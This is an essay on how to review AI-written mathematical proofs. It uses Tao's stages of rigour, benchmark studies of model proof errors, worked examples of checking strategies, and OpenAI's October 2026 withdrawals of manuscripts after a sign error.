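Not every error is so serious. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, June 2026) reports how four AI systems did on ten new problems, a test Tao discusses in his August essay. Referees did not know which system had written a proof. According to Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch*, they could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. The best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

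A chart published by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences divides the minor revisions into those for mathematical errors and those for inadequate citations. So referees considered some AI-written proofs nearly publishable despite mathematical errors. One would expect such errors from a post-rigorous author, although a careful author at the rigorous stage could also make an easily corrected error.

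In First Proof's next round, an incorrect solution could receive a negative score, while a blank page or a result presented as partial received zero for correctness. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), five systems each had 24 hours to solve another ten problems, and the organisers released the results on 14 October 2026. ProofCouncil passed nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. The problems and the scoring had changed since June, so the two rounds can't be combined into a single success rate or compared directly to measure progress.

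### Whether errors change as models improve

If Tao's stages described language models, stronger models would make different kinds of errors from weaker ones. The best evidence for such a difference comes from Arkoudas and Batzoglou, in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (May 2026). They asked 24 models, the oldest from late 2024, to write proofs in a formal language so small that a short prompt can explain it. The main proof-writing test had 400 fairly easy problems in propositional logic, which deals with statements built from words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if".

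A program checked every proof in two ways. The strict check rejected any proof with a mistake. The lenient check repaired simple syntax errors, such as missing brackets, and allowed small slips, such as confusing a statement with its double negation, but it still rejected steps that did not follow.

The difference between the two results shows how often a model had a good argument but wrote it down incorrectly. The score of GPT-4o, the weakest model, rose only from 10 to 15 per cent under the lenient check, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 60 to 94 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest, had little room to gain and went from 93 to 99 per cent.

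One of Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs had a sound plan, but the strict checker rejected it for grouping statements incorrectly. In the checker's language, "p and q and r" means "p and (q and r)", so the left part is just p, but the proof treated "p and q" as the left part. This is close to the translation error that Tao associates with the post-rigorous stage, though Gemini 2.5 Pro is a mid-2025 model that newer ones have overtaken.

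Arkoudas and Batzoglou then looked at the first error that remained under the lenient check. They distinguished six types:

- syntax that the checker could not repair
- a statement that the proof had not yet established
- a logical rule used on statements of the wrong form
- an assumption that was not a valid formula
- a wrong conclusion
- an undefined name

Grok-4, for instance, applied modus tollens to "if B then A" and "not B". The rule requires "not A", so the step mixes up the two halves of the conditional, a common mistake among beginners in logic.

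Weaker models failed on syntax more often, while the first errors of stronger models tended to be logical. Arkoudas and Batzoglou see a "developmental progression" in which models first learn to imitate the structure of proofs, then to obey the rules of syntax, and only later become limited by abstract reasoning. They caution that the strongest models failed too rarely for detailed statistical analysis. Claude Opus 4.5, at 99 per cent accuracy, failed on about four of the 400 problems, compared with about 340 for GPT-4o.

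The checker may also exaggerate the progression. It checks syntax before logic, so a proof with both kinds of error may count only as a syntax failure. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that many failed proofs contained both, especially those by weaker models. The count may therefore omit many of the weaker models' logical errors.

The small mistakes that the lenient check overlooked do not form a neat sequence either. In GPT-5's proofs, it overlooked 72 syntax errors and 274 slips in applying the rules. In proofs by the newer, stronger GPT-5.2, it overlooked 71 syntax errors and 8 such slips. So GPT-5.2 had nearly eliminated the slips in applying the rules but made about as many syntax errors as GPT-5.

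The progression, if it is real, differs from Tao's. His beginners work from examples and pictures before they learn to write formal proofs, but the weakest models could already imitate the form of a proof they could not construct. His experts sometimes write a correct idea down badly, but among the models this problem was most common in the middling ones and rare in the strongest. The two sequences are alike mainly in that mastering the formalism comes before the final stage.

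Strong models also sometimes chose a poor plan. In one problem, the model had to derive "A and C" from four premises, and A was the difficult part. GPT-5 concentrated on showing that A implies C and gave little attention to proving A itself. A teacher might call this poor judgement, but Tao's list of formal errors doesn't cover it unless it leads to a false or unsupported line.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often wrote an invalid step in a proof but rejected the same step when given it in isolation. This happened even with top models. This pattern resembles the rigorous stage, where an author usually sees a mistake once someone points it out. But rejecting a bad step is easier than replacing it with a good one, so the result does not show that the models could have repaired their proofs.

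Guo and colleagues tried to prevent errors by adding instructions to the problem, such as to check every step or avoid vague arguments. The best set of instructions raised the accuracy of ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 from 24.5 to 29 per cent. DeepSeek's R1 scored 37 per cent without the instructions and between 32.5 and 37.5 per cent with them. These results do not test Tao's claim about repair, because the advice was general and nobody showed the models their actual mistakes.

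Newer models write correct proofs far more often, but graders still describe their errors in similar terms. In 2025, graders found faulty steps, hidden assumptions and gaps in proofs for school problems. In 2026, graders found faulty logic in proofs for research problems and unjustified assumptions in proofs for competition problems. The problems, graders and categories were different, so the similarity could be misleading. None of these studies classifies the errors in long research manuscripts, such as those OpenAI released in October 2026.

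### The categories sorted by stage

The following table sorts the reported errors by the stages they could belong to. An asterisk marks a category that fits more than one stage.

| Error | Who reported it | Stages it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental misunderstanding of a concept | Schmitt and colleagues | Pre-rigorous |
| General claim based on a few cases | Guo and colleagues | Pre-rigorous |
| Logical rule used on statements of the wrong form | Arkoudas and Batzoglou | Pre-rigorous |
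| Proof of a weaker statement* | Guo and colleagues | Pre-rigorous, rigorous |
| Circular reasoning* | Guo and colleagues | Pre-rigorous, rigorous |
| Wrong example or invalid construction* | Guo and colleagues; Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Pre-rigorous, rigorous |
| Missing case, boundary or side condition* | Guo and colleagues; Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Rigorous, post-rigorous |
| Error in calculation or algebra* | Schmitt and colleagues; Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Rigorous, post-rigorous |
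| Syntax error in a formal language* | Arkoudas and Batzoglou | Rigorous, post-rigorous |
| Hidden or unjustified assumption* | Guo and colleagues; Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | All three |
| Invalid inequality bound* | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | All three |
| Step that does not follow* | Guo and colleagues; Schmitt and colleagues; Arkoudas and Batzoglou | All three |
| Vague or incomplete argument* | Guo and colleagues | All three |
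| Invented theorem or reference | Schmitt and colleagues | None |

The error categories that clearly belong to one stage are relatively rare. The common ones fit all three, including the four dominant types from 2025, incorrect logic (the most common error in research problems) and unjustified assumptions (the most common in the Lean-based data). Another reader might assign a few entries to different stages, but this broad pattern would probably hold. We therefore can't infer much from these label counts about how often models make pre-rigorous, rigorous or post-rigorous errors.

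Invented references do not fit Tao's three stages. A student may misremember a theorem, but Tao does not describe anyone making up a paper to support a step. A reviewer who looked only for the mistakes Tao lists would have no reason to check whether each citation exists.

The categories also record only which steps are wrong, which is one of the four observations that could distinguish the stages. In the Lean-based data, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues automatically labelled every step after the first error as incorrect, whether or not it depended on the faulty step, so the labels don't show whether an error spreads.

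### What "unjustified assumption" can hide

The label is ambiguous even when it applies to a single line. One of the examples published by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues is a proof about 1,985 different natural numbers whose prime factors are all less than 26. The theorem states that the product of some four of them is a fourth power, such as 2⁴ = 16 or 12⁴ = 20,736.

There are nine primes below 26. The proof sorts the numbers by whether each of these primes occurs an odd or an even number of times in their prime factorisation, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. When two numbers have the same pattern, every prime occurs an even number of times in their product, so the product is a square.

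The proof then claims that any n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. Lean rejected the corresponding line, and the classifier labelled the step an unjustified assumption. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues agree that the argument as written does not justify the number of pairs.

However, the step is sound when read as ordinary mathematics. As long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must share a pattern, so we can remove that pair and repeat. When no such pair remains, at most 512 numbers are left, so we have removed at least (n − 512)/2 pairs. For 1,985 numbers, that is at least 737 pairs. The proof describes this procedure, though very briefly.

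The next step has a real gap. The proof takes the square root of each pair's product and assumes that different pairs always have different square roots. But the pairs (2, 72) and (8, 18) both have the product 144, whose square root is 12. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made their first objection at this step, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof.

One sentence fills the gap. If the products of two pairs have the same square root r, each product is r², so the product of all four numbers is r⁴, as the theorem requires. Tao's scheme allows at least two explanations for the omission. An author at the rigorous stage might have missed the case, or a post-rigorous author might have thought it too obvious to write down. Another possible explanation is that the model had learned the standard argument, since the theorem is a problem from the 1985 International Mathematical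 Olympiad.

Gemini's claim that three values implied a quadratic formula was also an unjustified assumption, but no extra sentence could have justified it, because the correct formula is not quadratic.

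## Reading the proof: the whole argument first, then the steps

The prose of an AI-written proof gives a reviewer few clues about where its mistakes are, and the common error labels don't narrow the search much either. It makes more sense to read the proof twice, first asking whether the whole argument could be right and then checking its steps, than to start line by line from the top. A reviewer who starts line by line may check carefully for a week and then find a counterexample that would have taken five minutes to find.

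### Local errors and global objections

Tao distinguishes two ways of finding fault with a proof. A reader can point to a local error, which is a step that does not follow from the ones before it, or raise a global objection, which shows that the whole argument must fail but may not show where.

Tao's example concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. When n is 2 there are many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Suppose someone offers a 40-page proof of the theorem that never depends on n being greater than 2. The same argument would then prove that 3² + 4² cannot equal 5², so the reviewer knows that at least one step must be false, even before finding it.

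Such an objection is hard to answer by patching the proof. An author who learns that line 212 does not follow may well be able to repair it, but if the new version also works for exponent 2, it is still wrong. The author has to add a step that holds for exponents from 3 upwards and fails for 2, which usually takes a new idea. This matters more when the author is a model that can produce another version in a minute, because the reviewer can ask about exponent 2 each time instead of having to find a new local error.

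### The first pass

The most direct test of a theorem is to look for a counterexample. The reviewer tries the smallest and most extreme values, and a computer can often extend the search. Gemini 2.5 Pro fitted a quadratic formula to three values, and calculating enough further values would have shown that the formula was wrong.

Following a special case through the argument also helps. The made-up proof of Goldbach's conjecture fails at 12, which it splits into 3 + 9. Testing only the statement would have missed this, because 12 = 5 + 7 satisfies the conjecture.

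Next, the reviewer can list the theorem's hypotheses and find where the proof uses each one. For example, every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, including both endpoints, is bounded, meaning that its values stay between two fixed numbers. If a proof of this never uses the fact that the interval includes 0, it must be wrong, because it would also apply to 1/x on the numbers greater than 0 and up to 1, where 1/x is continuous but grows without limit as x approaches 0.

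A proof can be correct even if it never mentions one of the theorem's hypotheses. The author may have assumed more than necessary, or may have used the hypothesis implicitly, by applying a theorem that requires it. The omission shows that the proof is wrong only if the theorem is false without that hypothesis.

Tao's exponent 2 test is similar, but the reviewer changes a number or an object in the theorem and checks whether the argument would still work. This requires knowing some false statements that resemble the true one. An analyst interviewed for *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) said he had "a big bag of examples and counterexamples" for his own field and could judge whether the flow of an argument was right. In number theory, which he knew less well, he had to check every step.

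These tests are quick because the work depends more on the theorem than on the length of the proof. Trying n = 2 takes about as long for a 100-page proof as for a ten-page one, provided the reviewer can search the text for the places where n matters. The review also ends once one test shows that the proof fails, at least until the author offers a new idea.

The first pass mainly catches errors that spread to the conclusion, which Tao expects from authors at the pre-rigorous and rigorous stages. A post-rigorous author's slips should leave the main argument intact, so the reader would find no global objection.

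### What the first pass cannot find

A true theorem has no counterexamples, even if its proof is bad. The exponent 2 test can still expose a bad proof of a true theorem, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, but only if the same argument would also prove something false, and many bad arguments would not.

A good example comes from an eye-tracking experiment that Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, ran at Loughborough University. One of the arguments they showed to readers contains the claim that any number with remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor with the same remainder. With this claim, one can "prove" that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1:

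1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, and list them.
2. Multiply them all together, multiply the result by 4, and add 1.
3. The new number leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, so by the claim, one of the listed primes divides it.
4. But dividing the new number by any prime on the list leaves remainder 1, which is a contradiction.

We find no error on the first pass. The theorem is true, and the argument has the usual form of a proof by contradiction. Replacing the number 4 with any larger whole number doesn't reveal an error either, because the conclusion is still true, by a theorem Dirichlet proved in the nineteenth century.

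Yet the claim is false. The number 9 leaves remainder 1, but its only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3. A reviewer will find this only by stopping at step 3 and testing the claim on a suitable number. Testing 5, 13 or 17 would not reveal the error, because they are prime and so satisfy the claim.

The first pass is therefore more useful for theorems whose truth is in doubt than for contest problems or lemmas that experts already believe.

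### Do mathematicians read in this order?

Weber's experiment suggests that mathematicians check the overall form of a proof before its details. He asked eight research mathematicians, none of whom specialized in number theory, to think aloud while judging arguments in that field. He said that students had written four of the arguments and that the other four were the kind a mathematician might submit to an expository journal.

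Seven of the eight mathematicians first worked out what type of proof they were reading and whether its assumptions were legitimate, then checked the individual lines. One argument was meant to show that n is divisible by 3 whenever n² is, but its second line set n equal to 3m. A mathematician immediately rejected it for assuming the conclusion. Another saw that a proof began with the case where n² is odd, and looked further down to check that it also covered the even case.

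Several of the eight also said that they read quickly through a proof to get the overall argument before studying the details. This seems to be common. Mejía-Ramos and Weber (2014), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, surveyed 118 mathematicians at top American departments, and 92 per cent agreed that they often skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line.

Eye-tracking data do not support claims that mathematicians skim a proof before reading it closely. Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they judged six short proofs. On average, the mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time. Someone who skimmed the proof first would have reached it much sooner.

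Weber and Mejía-Ramos objected that averages can hide individual skimmers. By their count, half the mathematicians had finished a first read-through of one proof within the first 30 per cent of their reading time. Inglis and Alcock replied in *Skimming* that a single glance at the last line may not be evidence of skimming. One mathematician's eyes reached that line after 0.6 per cent of the reading time, probably because of a blink or a head movement, and did not return to it until 51 per cent.

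The proofs in that experiment were short, so there was little to skim. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, repeated it with ten mathematicians who read research papers of their own choice, between 4 and 53 pages long. They counted a reader as skimming if their attention reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the time, and none of the ten did this. The mathematicians were reading to summarise the paper, not to judge it, but this may not matter much, because Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences in eye movements between the two tasks.

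The two sets of results are compatible, because a mathematician can notice that a proof assumes its conclusion without having skimmed to the end. But none of these experiments tested whether readers look for counterexamples to the theorem or for unused hypotheses, or whether doing so makes them more accurate. So we can't claim that experts are known to start with a global pass. The reason to start with one is that it takes little effort and can save a lot of work.

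The experiments provide more evidence about how experts check individual steps. In the 2012 recordings, mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof and students about 53 times, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. Mathematicians spent 45 per cent of their time on the formulae, and students 55 per cent. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason why each line follows from the one before.

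To test this, they took the argument with the false claim about remainders and separated the lines that need a reason from those that do not, such as definitions. Mathematicians looked back to the previous line and forward again an average of 14.9 more times where a reason was needed than where it was not. For students the difference was only 5.0. All the mathematicians rejected the argument, but only 55 per cent of the students did.

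### The second pass

Before checking steps, the reviewer should decide what the proof may take for granted. In one of Weber's student arguments, the writer went from "3 divides n × n" to "3 divides n" without giving a reason. The step follows from a standard fact about primes, which all eight mathematicians recognised, but five called the proof invalid, two called it valid, and one declined to judge without knowing whether the student's class had covered that fact.

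Such disagreements are common for some proofs and rare for others. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 mathematicians about one undergraduate calculus argument and found substantial disagreement. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) showed 94 mathematicians five arguments and found strong consensus on the typical ones. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that more than 98 per cent of those mathematicians agreed on three of the five, while 62 per cent accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39 per cent a purely visual one. A reviewer's notes should therefore distinguish a false step from a true one that needs more explanation for its readers.

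It helps if the reviewer first assumes that all the lemmas are true and checks only how the proof combines them. If the lemmas don't imply the theorem, there is no need to check their proofs yet. This applies what *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011) describes as "modular" reading, in which a mathematician groups the lines into a few larger moves and asks whether these would be enough to give the theorem.

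The reader then checks the individual steps. The following table lists the main checks and the stages at which we would expect each kind of error, based on Tao's account.

| Check | What the reviewer does | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses of a cited theorem | Write out each condition and find the line that establishes it | All three |
| Existence and wording of a cited result | Find the source and compare the two statements | None if invented; rigorous if misread |
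| Bounds and signs | Substitute numbers, including negative and extreme ones | All three |
| Missing cases | List the cases, including zero, one and equality | Rigorous, post-rigorous |
| Circularity | Trace what each lemma relies on | Pre-rigorous, rigorous |
| Terms that change meaning | Put the definition in place of the term | All three |
| Steps called routine | Write the step out in full | All three |

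Most of the checks catch errors from more than one stage, so working out the author's stage would not shorten the list much. A reviewer who tried might also mistake a fluent model for a post-rigorous author and skip the check for circular reasoning.

**Cited theorems.** Some theorems allow a limit and an integral to be exchanged, but only under certain conditions. An example shows why the conditions matter. Suppose a function equals n between 0 and 1/n and is zero everywhere else. The area under it is 1 for every n. But as n grows, the function eventually becomes zero at any fixed point, so the area under the limit is 0. A proof that exchanges the limit and the integral without checking the conditions could conclude that 1 = 0.

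The reviewer should also compare the cited result with its source word for word. A published theorem may hold only for sufficiently large n, or only up to a constant factor, while the proof needs it for every n or with an exact bound. The reviewer should not reject a result just because it is unfamiliar, as some of the graders in the study by Schmitt and colleagues did when they wrongly marked down correct proofs.

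**Bounds, signs and cases.** Substituting numbers into an inequality is quick and catches many errors. For instance, an author may conclude from x < y that 1/x > 1/y. This is true for 2 and 3 but false for −1 and 1. The step works whenever x and y have the same sign, so the author has missed the case where their signs differ. Testing small values would also have turned up n = 3, which Tao overlooked in his Maclaurin paper.

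**Circularity.** Most circular arguments are harder to spot than one that sets n equal to 3m in the second line. A student might show that (sin x)/x approaches 1 as x approaches 0 by using L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces the top and bottom of a fraction with their derivatives. This gives (cos x)/1, which does approach 1. But the usual proof that the derivative of sin x is cos x relies on that same limit of (sin x)/x. Every statement in the student's argument is true, so to find the circularity, the reviewer has to ask how the derivative formula is proved.

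The mathematicians at Loughborough split six to six on one of the proofs over a similar worry. One mathematician wanted to know how the author had defined the exponential function and the logarithm, since either can be defined in terms of the other, and what needs proof depends on the choice.

**Changes of meaning.** The symbols that change meaning during a proof are often constants. Suppose a proof shows on page 2 that a quantity is at most C, where C may depend on n. If the proof then uses C on page 9 as the same number for every n, it relies on a uniform bound that it hasn't shown. Writing C(n) instead of C throughout makes the problem visible.

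**Routine steps.** Greiffenhagen (2023), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, notes that a significant error may lie in the steps that authors leave out. He repeats a joke by the mathematician Ralph Boas that when Salomon Bochner calls a step "obvious", you can work it out in half an hour, but when John von Neumann does, you can prove it in three months if you are a genius. The joke depends on knowing who is speaking, but in an AI-written proof, "clearly" may stand for a line of algebra or for the main difficulty. The reviewer should therefore write out the step, or enough of it to see that it works.

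Mathematicians rarely go to such lengths for every line. Weber counted 225 occasions on which one of his participants judged a statement in a proof. They accepted 122 immediately, rejected 20 and could not decide about six. They accepted the other 77 after some thought, in several different ways:

- 15 by constructing a short proof of the step
- 33 by an informal argument
- 19 by looking only at examples
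- 10 in other ways.

Two participants checked true statements by trying a number. One tested a formula on 8, although the proof concerned only numbers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The other accepted a statement about all even numbers after trying 2.

But examples can mislead. The value of n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. An example can show that a step is false, but the reviewer needs an argument before accepting a step the proof depends on. An argument is especially important if a grader has already removed the drafts with obvious errors.

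### Trusting the author

The mathematicians in Weber's study could accept so much at once partly because the statements were simple. But six of the eight also said they would check a student's proof differently from a mathematician's, and four said they would be quicker to assume a dubious step was wrong if a student had written it. With a colleague's proof, one of them would assume the steps were probably correct and work hard to justify each one, which he put down to "trusting the source".

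Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, tested this by giving nine mathematicians three short proofs with some details missing. They first said that a colleague had presented the proofs in a lecture, and most of the mathematicians accepted them. Then they attributed the same text to a student, and the mathematicians became more critical. The colleague's version always came first, so rereading the proofs may have made the mathematicians stricter. But one said she had read the colleague's proof assuming it would be "correct and good".

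Trust plays a part in peer review too. Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 editors of mathematics journals and eight people who worked for publishers, and reports that referees typically do not read a paper line by line. They often know the key places to check, look more closely at anything suspicious, and consider the author's reputation. That reputation counts only in areas where the author has a record, and authors who often publish sloppy papers can get a bad reputation.

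One of the nine mathematicians whom Weber and Mejia-Ramos interviewed said that even as a referee, he does not always have time to check every detail. He asks whether the theorem is likely to be true and what the author needs to show, then finds the big idea. If the idea works, he expects that the details probably will too.

For a human expert this is a reasonable but far from safe bet. Lamport (2019) explains in *Errors in Proofs* that his estimate of errors in published papers comes from George Bergman, a mathematician who reviewed published articles. Bergman read them carefully and found errors in many that had passed peer review. Still, someone who has a good idea for a proof normally has to work through the details to write it up. They have probably explained it to colleagues and would be embarrassed if it failed.

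These reasons mostly do not apply to a language model. It can state a good idea without working out the details correctly. Daniel Litt found crucial mistakes of this kind in tedious calculations. The model also has no reputation to lose, and its successes on unrelated problems are weak evidence about this one.

Other evidence can restore some of the lost trust. If a mathematician submits the proof and says which steps they have checked, the reviewer can rely on them for those steps, as with any other colleague. The reviewer can also consider how experts graded the same system on similar problems. In the experiments described here, readers believed that people had written the proofs, so the results do not show whether mathematicians actually trust AI-written proofs less or only think they should.

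When a step looks odd, a generous reviewer may supply the missing reason from their own knowledge and give the proof credit for it, while a suspicious one may reject a correct step because it is unfamiliar. Writing the missing reason down avoids both mistakes. If the reason works, the reviewer has filled a gap and knows where it was. If the reviewer can't find a reason after a fair effort, the step stays on a list of open questions for the author.

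### Where to spend the checking time

Small doubts about individual steps add up in a long proof. Weber and Mejia-Ramos suggest that a reader's confidence in a whole proof is the product of their confidence in each step. If each of 200 steps independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, the whole proof has about an 82 per cent chance of being correct. At 99 per cent per step, that falls to about 13 per cent.

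Few reviewers can check 200 steps carefully. Suppose a reviewer has time for 40, exactly one step is false, and the reviewer will recognise the error if they check that step. A reviewer who picks the 40 at random will find the error 40/200 = 20 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that 30 of the steps have something in common that the reviewer can recognise in advance. They might all cite an outside theorem, for example. The reviewer checks all 30, then uses the remaining time on 10 of the other 170 steps, chosen at random. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the false step is among the 30, the chance of finding it is

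0.60 + 0.40 × 10/170 ≈ 0.62.

So the reviewer finds the error about 62 per cent of the time, three times as often as with a random choice. But if only 5 per cent of errors lie in those 30 steps, the same plan gives

0.05 + 0.95 × 10/170 ≈ 0.11.

The reviewer now does worse than they would by ignoring the categories. The table also includes a more cautious plan, in which the reviewer checks 15 of the 30 steps and 25 of the others.

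| Plan | 60% of errors in the 30 steps | 15% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps at random | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All 30, plus 10 others | 62% | 20% | 11% |
| 15 of the 30, plus 25 others | 36% | 20% | 16% |

The plans are equally good when the 30 steps contain 15 per cent of the errors, because those steps make up 15 per cent of the proof. Concentrating on them is worthwhile only if they contain more than that. The error counts from graded proofs are therefore not enough to decide where to look. If a tenth of all errors involve misused theorems, checking citations first is worthwhile only if fewer than a tenth of the steps cite a theorem. The graders did not count the correct steps, so we cannot tell from their counts whether this is the case.

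Tao's stages could mislead a reviewer into checking a model's proof as they might check a post-rigorous author's, by concentrating on the new and difficult steps. If the model's mistakes tend to be in routine calculations, this is worse than picking steps at random.

Choosing the wrong steps to check also gives false reassurance. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the proof contains one false step, then checks the 30 steps and 10 others and finds nothing wrong. That chance falls to about 27 per cent if 60 per cent of errors really do lie in the 30 steps, but only to about 47 per cent if 5 per cent do. The work and the result are the same in both cases, so the reviewer cannot tell which one applies.

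Checking steps at random is more likely to find an error when a proof has many mistakes. If five of the 200 steps are false, a random choice of 40 includes at least one of them about 68 per cent of the time. A single false step in an otherwise correct proof is much harder to find, and the failed solutions that Schmitt and colleagues describe usually fail this way.

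## Deciding whether a wrong step is fatal

A reviewer who finds a false step in a proof still has to decide whether the error is fatal. The author may be able to correct it in one line, or the theorem itself may be false. The reviewer often can't tell which from the step alone, because the same mistake can appear in a repairable proof and in an attempted proof of a false theorem.

### One mistake in three proofs

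The dominated convergence theorem is one of the results that let an author exchange a limit and an integral. It guarantees that the areas under a sequence of functions approach the area under their limit, provided that two conditions hold:

- At each point x, the values f₁(x), f₂(x), f₃(x) and so on approach a limit f(x).
- There is a function g, with a finite area under it, that is at least as large as every |f_n| at every point. The same g must work for every n.

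Mathematicians call a function like g integrable. The theorem works because the area under g is finite. Near a problem point such as x = 0, that area is as small as we like over a short enough interval. The area under each f_n there is no larger, so a fixed amount of area under the f_n can't stay in an interval that shrinks to nothing.

Let f_n and h_n be two sequences of functions on the interval from 0 to 1. The function f_n, from the earlier example about limits and integrals, equals n when x lies between 0 and 1/n, and 0 elsewhere. The function h_n equals √n on the same range, and 0 elsewhere. At any fixed point, both are 0 once n is large enough, so both have the limit 0.

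Suppose an author writes the same sentence about each sequence, "These functions are never larger than 1/x, so by dominated convergence their integrals tend to 0." The bound is correct, because if x is less than 1/n, then 1/x is greater than n and so also greater than √n. But the area under 1/x from a to 1 is ln(1/a), which grows without limit as a approaches 0. So 1/x is not integrable, and the bound does not justify using the theorem.

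For f_n, the conclusion is false, because the area is 1 for every n.

The conclusion is true for h_n because the area is √n × 1/n = 1/√n, which is 1/2 for n = 4 and 1/10 for n = 100. The proof needs only a better bound, such as x^(−1/2) = 1/√x. This bound works because 1/√x is greater than √n when x is less than 1/n, and the area under 1/√x from 0 to 1 is 2. The author changes one exponent and keeps the rest of the proof.

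No bound can repair the argument for f_n. Any suitable g must be at least n on the piece from 1/(n + 1) to 1/n. That piece has width 1/(n(n + 1)), so it adds at least 1/(n + 1) to the area under g. The total area is therefore at least 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit.

Another case falls in between. Let k_n equal n/ln(n + 2) between 0 and 1/n, and 0 elsewhere. Its area, 1/ln(n + 2), tends to 0 slowly and is still about 0.07 when n is a million. But the pieces add up to at least 1/(2 ln 3) + 1/(3 ln 4) + 1/(4 ln 5) + …, and this sum is infinite too. So no suitable g exists, and the author can't prove the result by dominated convergence, even though multiplying height by width proves it in one line.

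| Height between 0 and 1/n | Area | Do the areas tend to 0? | Does a better bound repair the proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1 | No | No |
| √n | 1/√n | Yes | Yes, 1/√x |
| n/ln(n + 2) | 1/ln(n + 2) | Yes | No, it needs a different argument |

A reviewer therefore has to decide both whether the theorem is true and whether this approach can prove it. For k_n, the theorem is true, but this approach cannot prove it.

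### What the example means for Tao's stages

A reader who saw only the sentence about 1/x could place its author at any of Tao's stages. A beginner may have learned that the theorem needs a bound but not why. A careful student may have forgotten to check the area under 1/x. An expert may have known that the spikes lose their area and written down the first bound that came to mind.

The expert explanation is more plausible for h_n than for f_n, because someone with good intuition would probably multiply the height of f_n by its width and notice that the area stays at 1. To that extent, Tao is right to connect an author's intuition with the seriousness of their errors. But good intuition only makes serious errors less likely. An expert could still write the sentence about f_n, where it is false, and a beginner could write it about h_n and make a repairable error by luck.

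The reviewer also can't tell from the graders' labels how serious the mistake is, since "theorem misapplication" would fit all three mistakes. To find out, the reviewer has to work with the functions themselves.

### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an internal model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and a further 27 per cent as solved in special cases.

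According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the first withdrawals came on 7 October, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three was about Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds, a topic in algebraic geometry.

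OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Leech and colleagues gave the same two totals on 10 October and said it was normal for frontier mathematics that 14 papers needed repairs. OpenAI keeps a public correction record with the manuscripts, where readers can check a manuscript's current status before relying on it.

The 14 revisions included more than repairs to proofs. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, lists patched proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and one outdated citation. Replacing a citation may leave the mathematics untouched, but correcting a statement changes what the manuscript claims, and anyone who had used the old statement would need to recheck their own work. The 14 are therefore not a count of repairable errors in the strict sense, where the theorem and the main line of proof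 survive.

Signs matter most when an argument depends on terms cancelling. For example, 1 − 3 + 3 − 1 is 0, but 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 is 8. If an author builds an object that exists only when such a sum is zero, and the correct signs are all plus, the object does not exist. A wrong sign can also be harmless. If an author writes a + b instead of a − b, but uses only the fact that its size is at most |a| + |b|, the step still works because the bound holds for both. These examples are made up, and the October sign error that brought down three papers may have worked differently.

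### Which stage fits the October corrections?

The withdrawn papers fit the rigorous stage better than the other two, but not perfectly. A wrong sign is one of Tao's examples for that stage. The error also spread through an argument and into two more papers, whereas he expects a post-rigorous author's slips to leave the main argument valid. But he says that authors at the rigorous stage can often repair an error once they see it, and OpenAI withdrew these papers instead of repairing them. According to 金融界, a company spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't repair.

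A day is little time to decide that an error is beyond repair. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and within months the people checking it had found a serious gap. Nobody knew whether the gap was fatal until September 1994, when Wiles and Richard Taylor got round it. The October withdrawals likewise show that nobody found a quick repair, but not that the theorems are false.

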